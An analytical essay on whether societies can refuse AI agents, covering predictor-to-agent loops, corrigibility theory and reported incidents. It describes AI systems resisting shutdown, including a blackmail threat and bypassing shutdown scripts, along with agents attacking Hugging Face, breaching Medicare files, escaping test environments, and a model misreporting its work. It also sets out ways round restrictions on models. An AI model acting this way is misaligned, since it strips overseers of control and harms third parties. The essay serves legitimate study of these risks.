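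His second argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will also be better at thinking. He argues that the best agent can do anything the best tool can, and sometimes more, because an agent can always choose to only answer. He adds that a system can learn or reason better if it chooses which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next.

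A researcher who can choose each experiment based on earlier results may need many fewer experiments. Suppose she wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses, and each test reliably shows whether a dose works. She can finish in ten tests if she picks each dose after seeing the last result, because she can halve the range every time. If she has to fix the list in advance, she may need more than a thousand.

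This argument goes wrong by counting very different things as actions. A system that selects which words in a question to focus on most is choosing its own computation, but this gives it no power over anyone. Similarly, one part of Scientist AI picks which explanations to consider before answering. Scientist AI can also propose the ten doses one at a time and let a person run the tests. Bengio's design rules out only training that rewards the system for its effects on the world.

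That restriction can still slow learning. Under the rules in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, a system cannot learn from anything people observe after a prediction goes out until a later training run on a larger fixed dataset. A system that acts, sees the result and adjusts immediately could learn faster, especially about subjects where no good data exist yet. The second argument therefore depends on how much of an AI system's ability must come from such experience, which researchers can measure.

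### How a predictor becomes an agent

Even if a non-agentic system can match agents in intelligence, it may not stay non-agentic. A programmer can turn a good predictor of text into an agent with a short program that runs a loop:

1. The user types a goal, such as a week in Lisbon for under 900 euros.
2. The program gives the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far, and asks what a competent assistant would do next.
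3. The model predicts the next piece of text, perhaps a command to search for flights on certain dates.
4. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
5. It returns to step 2 and repeats until the model's output announces that the trip is booked or the money runs out.

The model in this loop only predicts text, and it needs no memory because the program keeps the record, but the model and the program together form an AI agent.

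A system that gives only probabilities needs a slightly different loop. The program lists five possible actions and gets the system's probability that the trip will be booked within the budget if each action comes next. If the probabilities are 20, 35, 60, 10 and 5 percent, the program takes the third action and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could ask a Scientist AI how to achieve some goal and keep feeding it what happens after each action, and that preventing this takes security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

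A tool AI may itself suggest that its user make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources the user has. Those resources include the AI, which may be more capable than anything else the user owns, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. An honest tool would give that advice even if it had no wish for power, and a user in a hurry might take it.

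A predictor in a loop may still be a poor agent. If it gets each step right 98 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. Small gains in the predictor's accuracy can therefore make an unreliable agent reliable, without any change to the program that runs it.

### From chatbots to agents since 2023

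OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a system that only produced text. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and about two weeks later a game developer turned the model into an agent by publishing Auto-GPT, a free program that ran it in a loop of this kind. Auto-GPT attracted enormous interest but often got stuck or repeated itself, and good agents took much longer to build.

OSWorld tests how well AI systems operate an ordinary computer. When researchers introduced it in April 2024, the best system completed about 12 percent of the tasks and people completed about 72 percent. OpenAI reported 38 percent in January 2025 for the model behind Operator, its browsing agent. Anthropic reported 61 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, on a corrected version of the test. Part of the improvement came from training models specifically to use computers, so these systems were no longer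 just predictors run in a loop.

The economic half of Gwern's case has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that companies are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Companies began building agents once the models were good enough, contrary to Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would stay in tool form by default.

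Evidence on intelligence is more mixed. GPT-4 learned most of what it knew by predicting text that people had already written, and it was probably the most capable model in public use when it appeared, which supports the tool side. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent. This supports Gwern's claim that AI systems gain a lot from learning to direct their own computation, although o1 needed no power over the outside world to solve those problems.

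The two kinds of agency may be hard to separate, though. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts that o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Bengio's group could answer that OpenAI rewarded o1 for results, which their design avoids. Both explanations fit the incident. Nobody has built a large Scientist AI, but one that matched o1 at mathematics and never did anything similar would be good evidence for Bengio's explanation.

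IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reported in November that a small company, Induction Labs, had trained a model on experience the model found for itself. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of using a computer's command line. This single result comes from a task where practice at acting should help most, so it provides little evidence about whether exploration would improve answers about medicine or physics.

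Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combined the two approaches by using a logic program, which is clearly a tool, in a laboratory that as a whole has some features of an agent. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) describes the system as designing and running its own experiments. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the logic program first searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. The researchers combined these patterns with chemical measurements to get 1,933 hypotheses, and chose those involving five amino acids for testing. A language model helped design the experiments and turned the plans into instructions for laboratory robots. One finding was that a compound called aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. People set the limits of the research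 and did some of the physical work.

No one has yet spent as much on an AI system designed without agency as a leading model costs. What companies have built since 2023 is therefore good evidence of what they will build when customers pay for agents and no law prevents it, but weaker evidence of what developers can build.

### What would have to stay off limits

Keeping a capable predictor from becoming an agent requires controlling what people do with it after training. The table lists the main things a government or developer could restrict.

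| Restriction | What it makes harder | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the file of numbers that training produces | Running the model without its guardrail | Stealing the file or training a similar model |
| Tools | Direct action by the developer's own product | Writing a separate program that reads the answers and acts on them |
| Running time and number of questions | Long tasks | Spreading the questions over many accounts, or using a better model that needs fewer steps |
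| Kinds of question | Asking for plans | Rephrasing a request for a plan as a series of predictions |

Control over the weights matters most. If they are public, anyone can delete the guardrail, write the loop and run it in private, which makes the other three restrictions almost unenforceable. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can monitor how customers use the model and look for signs of such a loop, such as questions that arrive every two seconds through the night, each containing the result of the previous one.

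Limits on running time are less precise. An agent that takes 200 steps and compares five options at each one needs 1,000 predictions, as many as a chemist screening 1,000 molecules, so a limit strict enough to stop the agent would also stop the chemist. To tell them apart, the company would have to look at what customers ask as well as how much they ask, which some customers would reasonably resent.

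A developer can design its own product without agency, as LawZero intends to, but it can't stop others from adding agency to a similar product. Only a rule that binds everyone could do that. Such a rule would amount to refusing a class of AI agents, and it would have most of the enforcement problems of any other refusal. Inspectors would have to find forbidden loops that turn a model into an agent, as well as forbidden training.

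Non-agentic AI therefore reduces what a society loses by refusing agents, but it does not remove the choice between the opt-out thesis and the design-only thesis. A country that bans highly capable agents but keeps excellent predictors gives up less than one that bans both, so its government can more easily justify the ban to patients and businesses. The country gives up the most where speed matters, and there its rivals will be most tempted to let AI systems act without human approval.

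Excellent predictors also make it more dangerous if someone breaks a ban on agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers banning agents while promoting language models as tools, but warns that people might build agents anyway. By then the tools might be so good at planning that the first agents to use them would be extremely capable. The post raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that the first agents are weak. This makes sense only if a ban is bound to fail. Someone who thinks a ban could hold for decades would prefer to limit how capable the predictors become, as Aguirre's caps would.

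## Building agents that stay under human control

Anyone who expects a ban on AI agents to fail can still ask for agents that people can correct and stop. The view that societies can only choose how agents are built depends on this option, because choosing among designs is worth little if people can't control any of them.

An off switch is enough to control a simple program, but it is less reliable for an agent that can foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to keep people from using its off switch, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

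### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. Designers usually give a machine a specific goal instead, and it pursues that goal as if it were exactly right. A machine built Russell's way would treat a person reaching for the off switch as a sign that it was about to do something she doesn't want.

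Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small game between a person and a robot. Russell was one of the group. The robot moves first and has three options:

- it acts at once, bypassing the person;
- it switches itself off;
- it proposes the action and waits, and the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it has only an estimate of how much the action is worth to her. Suppose a travel agent program is considering a cheap ticket that the traveller can't return. The program assigns a probability of 0.8 to the ticket suiting her (worth +10) and 0.2 to it ruining her plans (worth −20). Buying at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the program waits and she judges correctly, she allows the good purchase and blocks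 the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by letting a person who always judges correctly decide whether to switch it off. It does strictly better whenever it thinks its planned action could turn out either good or bad. The person's choice gives the robot free information, which can't hurt someone who is about to make a decision. This result holds only because her choice depends on what the action is worth to her. If lightning hit the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and gain nothing by waiting.

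People make mistakes, however. If the traveller errs with probability *e*, whether the ticket is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the program does better to buy the ticket without asking. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

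The threshold falls as the program becomes more confident. Suppose it has booked trips for the same traveller for years and now assigns a 99 percent probability that the ticket suits her. Buying at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the program waits only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Few people check that carefully. Buying without waiting does no harm if the program's confidence is justified, but people most need an off switch when that confidence is mistaken.

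Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In all these versions, the robot accepts control only while its estimate of human judgement is high enough.

### Why a shutdown button is hard to specify

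Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) said a corrigible system should obey a stop command, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other systems.

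They had already considered uncertainty about goals and thought it was not enough. They imagined an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist programmers who tried to stop it from drugging everyone. The programmers' mistake is in the rule for finding out what satisfies people, and the agent has no uncertainty about that rule. The off-switch game excludes this kind of mistake by assuming that the robot's goal really is the person's good.

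As a test case, Soares and colleagues took an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent that.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but the right reward is hard to find. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from finishing its task. If it earns 3 points for obeying a shutdown button, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it earns 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward of exactly 10 gives it no reason to interfere, and the reward would have to be adjusted constantly because the points the agent expects from its task keep changing.

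Soares and colleagues tried a variation on Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference. It keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects as much reward from being shut down as from carrying on. They found that such an agent has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. If it wrote software for the cranes on a building site, it would not spend even a second making them respond to the shutdown button. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault but makes an agent act as if it had false beliefs, so the agent may take bad gambles.

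The variation that Soares and colleagues tried also gives the agent a reason to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 points on average. The agent values each plan on the assumption that the button will stay unpressed. It could build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would value this plan at 10. With higher stakes, it might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it loses.

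Even the word "shutdown" needs a definition. If an agent runs a construction site, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. But if the agent had to take down what it had built, parts of it would have to keep running for days.

Soares and colleagues also opposed simply adding penalties for deception. An agent that gains by misleading people would look for ways to do it that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no incentive to mislead, but admitted that they didn't know how to build one.

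### Formal work since 2025

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that, under his assumptions, an agent that maximises a single score cannot meet all five requirements. The proof covers settings in which the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or cause disasters that its score rewards. He instead proposes five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes, and doing the task.

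The weights have to be far enough apart that lower priorities can't outweigh deference. Suppose the task can gain or lose at most 10 points. One set of weights that satisfies Nayebi's conditions makes deferring worth 86 points more than bypassing the person, while truthfulness, caution and the task can together make a difference of at most 85. The agent therefore waits however bad the person's judgement is. In the ticket example, if the traveller is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 2 and acting is worth 4, but the agent still waits. Keeping the person in control means accepting this loss when the person and the machine disagree.

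Nayebi also proved that corrigible agents need not be beneficial. An agent that would accept any correction can still do harm if its supervisor never corrects it. His guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant person who switches the agent off whenever letting it continue would be worse. He showed that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules after someone has tampered with it, though inspectors can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

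In practice, developers would have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. The worry about penalties also applies here, since an agent might do well on a learned measure of truthfulness without being truthful. Nayebi accepts that under his design this risk depends on the quality of the data and the tests. That may still be progress, because developers can improve both.

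The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests making agents indifferent to how long they run. Such an agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it has no reason to use resources to resist shutdown and run longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents on this principle to collect coins in a grid. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without favouring longer or shorter games.

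*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that this neutrality makes agents less useful. If three extra moves would let an agent collect a thousand more coins, a perfectly neutral agent would still choose between the short and the long game as if by tossing a coin, so it would take the extra moves only half as often as a non-neutral agent should. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts updates to that goal. The method is meant to satisfy four of the five requirements, with an extension meant to cover any agents that the modified agent builds.

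Nayebi proved results about idealised agents, and Cullen and colleagues worked with grids. Their results make it more plausible that corrigible agents are possible, but provide little evidence of how well these methods would work in the large language models behind commercial agents.

### Control without approving every step

An agent that always stops on command is still out of control if nobody knows when to give the command. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a broader account of control for weapons and began to extend it to self-driving cars. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without really controlling it. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

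Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An AI travel agent that always picks the cheapest flight may likewise seem to serve a traveller well until she brings her elderly father, who can't run for a connection.

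Tracing requires a link between what a system does and at least one human in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a manager who puts an AI agent in charge of benefit claims without finding out how it judges them is responsible for the claims it later wrongly rejects. This answers part of Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody is responsible for a computer's output.

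These conditions allow a lot of autonomy. The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators, so it doesn't have to ask its user about anything. On this account, an L5 agent might be under meaningful control while an L4 agent whose user approves every payment without looking is not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system under meaningful human control can still serve a bad purpose. They also leave open how reliably the system must track human reasons, since that depends on what people use it for. A law can fairly easily require a company to name a responsible person, but testing whether an agent responds to the right reasons is much harder, especially if it handles thousands of kinds of request.

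### Mitchell and colleagues' case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep control over which code an agent can run. They distinguish five levels of AI agent by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
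| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the program does overall |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, unless the agent leaves them a way to step in |

Mitchell and colleagues then considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how ceding control affects the benefits and risks for each. They concluded that risks to people rise with autonomy. At the first four levels, developers control the code available to the agent, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can get around a guardrail or create security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues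 found no clear benefit of full autonomy, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found there was no attack.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss two opposing views. The first makes no distinction between levels of agent, which they regard as a source of confusion. The second favors full autonomy because it could help explain human intelligence, compensate for human error, or lead to general AI that solves problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that if anyone builds such an AI, people should still keep some control over it.

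Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They collected research, surveys, product descriptions and news reports, and judged whether each risk rises or falls. That doesn't measure how large the risks are, and a risk that grows from tiny to small hardly justifies a ban. They also found that autonomy makes agents more helpful and sometimes more efficient, so their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit needs more support. They could answer that multi-step agents already provide most of the benefit, which is plausible for booking trips but less so for research that requires a lot of new software.

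The missile example supports human checks because the people were right. The off-switch game shows that human checks make results worse if people err often enough, as they did in Gwern's account of computer-assisted chess.

The boundary is also hard to apply. Coding agents already write and run programs for their users, and they stay out of the forbidden class only because Mitchell and colleagues define that class as agents that run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that breaks out of its constraints therefore becomes fully autonomous in this sense, even if nobody decided to build a fully autonomous agent.

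### Whether agents stop when someone tells them to

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 4, given access to fictional emails, threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment, which Thorstad reviews. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

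An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5, 2 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else, its rate fell to 2 percent. In a follow-up on three models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance by explaining exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system was about to replace them, which one would not expect if the models were trying to survive.

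Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophe. The experiments used only one kind of task, which was harmless, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. The models seem mostly to have put the task first and misunderstood the priorities. But an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested shutdown in more varied conditions. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and looked at what a model did next. They used seven models, six wordings, and ten positions in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings were split equally between software repairs, command-line tasks, and real conversations between developers and an agent. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the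 request came from its authorised operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent on real conversations, or roughly 1,200 failures in total. Based on the published percentages, the model had confirmed the signature in about 300 of them. In some cases it said it wanted to finish or submit its work first. Sometimes a model hurried to finish because it was ordered to stop and warned that it had used 95 percent of its computing budget.

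Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid false stop requests in files that the agent read while working. The correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
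| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a signature check to verify who was asking, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for impostors. An agent that obeys every stop request is easy to sabotage, while one that distrusts such requests may ignore its owner. Adding the check greatly reduced failures to stop for most models, so at least part of the problem lies in how developers connect a model to its operator.

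The experiment measured only whether a model's response amounted to stopping. None of the models faced a real attempt to cut its power, and little was at stake. The results are good evidence that commercial models don't yet stop reliably, but weak evidence that they would resist being shut down. Low rates of ignoring stop requests also matter more when many agents run at once. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.3 percent chance of ignoring a stop request, about four would keep running.

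### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, agents went well beyond what their developer had authorised. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Mitchell and colleagues worked at Hugging Face when they wrote their paper.

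METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on another company. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, trying to do well on their assigned task was enough to lead them to attack, even without a hostile goal.

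The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's report, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until the 20th. Even a perfectly obedient agent would not have helped during that week, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI has since introduced monitoring designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. That is much faster, but software can still do a lot of damage in that time.

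The incident shows that a leading developer's constraints can fail for hundreds of agents at once. By Mitchell and colleagues' definition, those agents had become fully autonomous. They were taking a test of hacking skills inside a laboratory, so the incident can't establish how often commercial agents exceed their authority.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for longer tasks with less human help, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to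 users.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model had improved in another way, becoming less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two changes may be connected, because an agent that persists has to distinguish obstacles it should overcome from limits it should respect. The press reports don't establish this, but Jain said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

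OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a launch on the day its rival Anthropic introduced a new model. This counts in favour of the design-only thesis. But the newer system was harder to control than the older one, and OpenAI alone decided what standard the system had to meet.

### When choosing a design means choosing whether to build

A society might adopt a rule that it will accept only agents people can reliably correct and stop. If developers can build such agents at a given level of capability, the society has chosen how agents are built. If they can't, the rule forbids every agent at that level, and the society has to refuse them or drop the rule. Soares and colleagues accepted this consequence in 2015, when they wrote that failure to make agents corrigible seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project".

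This is a problem for the strong form of the design-only thesis, which holds that societies can't refuse agents of great commercial or military value. If nobody knows how to control such agents, supporters of the thesis have to expect uncontrolled ones, and the remaining design choices matter much less. They can be optimistic only if they also believe that methods of control will keep up with what agents can do.

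People can still stop most current agents without the agents' cooperation, by cancelling their passwords or turning off a server. Whether an agent obeys stop requests reliably enough to be used depends on its job. Suppose an agent that books travel ignores one confirmed stop request in 200, and each failure costs its user a 900-euro trip. The average loss is 4.50 euros per stop request, which many customers would accept. The same failure rate in an agent that runs a power station would be a reason not to use it.

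For much more capable agents, the evidence is mostly theoretical, and Thorstad argues that the theory assumes too much. In his view, an agent that cared about human preferences would take an urgent request to stop as a warning of disaster, much like the robot in the off-switch game, and nobody has shown that future agents will care too little to heed it. He therefore doubts that developers should sacrifice much performance to prevent resistance. His criticism weakens the claim that such agents would resist, but it doesn't provide the evidence of compliance that a government needs when deciding whether to allow them.

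Developers reply that they learn to control agents by working on real ones. Amodei made this argument when he said the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about agent safety. OpenAI plans to train the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further for use in later versions. The shutdown experiments give the developers' reply some support. Theorists had studied off switches for a decade, but researchers needed real models to discover that a signature check could reduce Fable 5's failures on command-line tasks from 23 percent to none, or that a budget warning could make an agent hurry. A guardrail such as Scientist AI would also need tests on capable agents.

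The reply holds only while people can notice failures and recover from them. Hugging Face did recover, but it suffered the damage that OpenAI learned from. Lessons also have to carry over from one model to the next, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty and scope. Learning from real systems is therefore a good reason to keep testing agents whose mistakes can be repaired, but not to build one whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

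A government could permit only models that have been shown to stay under human control. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for something close to this, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Under such a rule, the society would decide whether to refuse each model based on its test results, so much would depend on the pass mark. If regulators had used Biyani and colleagues' main tests and required perfect compliance, all seven models would have failed. If they had allowed failures in up to 1 percent of tests in each of the three settings, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 would have passed.

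## When only some people, firms or countries refuse

A government that sets a pass mark for AI agents can enforce it only on its own territory. Most refusals are smaller, such as a customer avoiding her bank's agent or a publisher banning agents from its offices, while everyone else keeps using them. These partial refusals matter to the opt-out thesis because people can start them without waiting for a treaty.

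### Three conditions for a real opt-out

A person, firm or country has a real opt-out only if three conditions hold:

- another way exists to get what the agent provides;
- the refuser can bear the cost of using it;
- other people's agents don't impose the feared harm anyway.

Whether other people's use of AI agents matters to someone who refuses them depends on why they refuse. A man who avoids shopping agents because he enjoys choosing his own shoes can keep choosing them whatever his neighbours do. But if he refuses because he is worried about shop assistants' jobs, his refusal alone will save almost none of those jobs.

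Suppose a bank closes its branches and telephone lines and serves customers only through agents. A customer who objects can switch if another bank still employs clerks. If that bank charges 8 euros more a month and its branch is 40 minutes away by bus, most people with jobs could manage that, but a pensioner who can't walk far might not. A customer who switches would talk to a clerk, but the clerk might only be reading out an agent's decision on her loan.

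Alternatives get more expensive per user as people abandon them. If clerks cost the second bank a million euros a year, the cost is 10 euros per customer when 100,000 customers use them, but 200 euros when only 5,000 do. For the last few people who refuse, lock-in takes the form of this rising cost. A law can keep the alternative available by spreading its cost over all customers. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that entitles customers of large companies to speak to a person.

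For a firm, the hardest condition is usually cost. An insurance broker might earn 100 euros per sale and spend 95, including 30 on office work. If rivals with the same costs use AI agents to halve their office costs, they spend 80 and can cut their price to 90. If the broker matches that price without using agents, it loses 5 euros on every sale. To break even, it needs customers who will pay about 6 percent more to deal with people. Some will, but probably not enough to support every broker in the country.

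A law banning all brokers from using AI agents would remove this pressure, just as a law covering every AI company in a country could end a race between them. The ban would work only while customers can't buy the same insurance from abroad.

### How far agents have spread

Firms don't yet seem to be under as much pressure as the broker. In July 2026, 22 percent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. The question covers every kind of AI, including chatbots, so the share using agents must be lower. Larger companies are moving faster. The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40 percent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

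But only 37 percent of the companies in McKinsey's survey reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than the year before. If most companies that use AI see no effect on their profit, rivals that do without it can't be losing much. That could change quickly once agents become reliable enough to work without supervision.

The Census figure also doesn't mean that the other 78 percent of firms have refused AI. A roofer may have no use for it, and a restaurant owner may be waiting for a cheaper version. Many employees use an agent because their manager told them to, so use doesn't imply consent either. To find out how free people are to refuse, researchers would have to survey those who *want* to avoid agents about whether they manage to and what they give up.

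### A country that other people's agents can reach

A country without AI developers can forbid its own firms and offices to use agents and rely instead on human workers and AI that only answers questions. The cost depends on how much of its income comes from exports that rivals can make more cheaply with agents. A country that depends on tourism could probably bear the cost more easily than one that sells software.

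A country that refuses AI agents has much less control over those that run elsewhere. An incident in Australia, which had not refused agents but had not invited this one, illustrates the problem. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent was supposed to find published statistics. When it couldn't get the data in the normal way, it exploited a weakness in the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and reached internal files, but it saw no individual patient records.

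The breach happened on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI discovered it in July or August (TechRadar gives both months) but emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, only on 10 September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might have stayed undiscovered without that email. OpenAI's agents had taken data from at least five Australian government websites, some of it not public, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents.

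An Australian ban on using agents would not have prevented any of this, because an American company was running the agents in its own training and tests. The known damage was small, and human hackers have attacked government websites for decades. But the case clearly fails the condition about other people's agents. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. That is probably good advice, but it means people who never chose agents have to pay for defences against them.

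A country in this position can still make foreign developers liable for damage, or deny them its market if they won't cooperate. The Australian government is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. These measures regulate how other people build and run agents. They reduce the harm from carelessness, but they offer little protection against a developer with no business in the country, and none against a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control.

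### How the Amish choose

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in the United States and Canada, have refused technologies selectively for more than a century. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own *Ordnung*, a set of mostly unwritten rules that members review together twice a year, before communion. When a new device appears, they care less about whether it works than about how it will affect the community.

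The answers can look odd to outsiders:

- Most districts forbid members to own or drive a car but let them ride in someone else's, since a family with its own car could easily live and work far from its neighbours.
- Many keep telephones out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed by the road, where a farmer can call the vet but is unlikely to chat all evening.
- Most refuse electricity from the public grid but accept batteries, and workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine.
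- In many places a tractor may power machinery at the barn but may not work in the fields.

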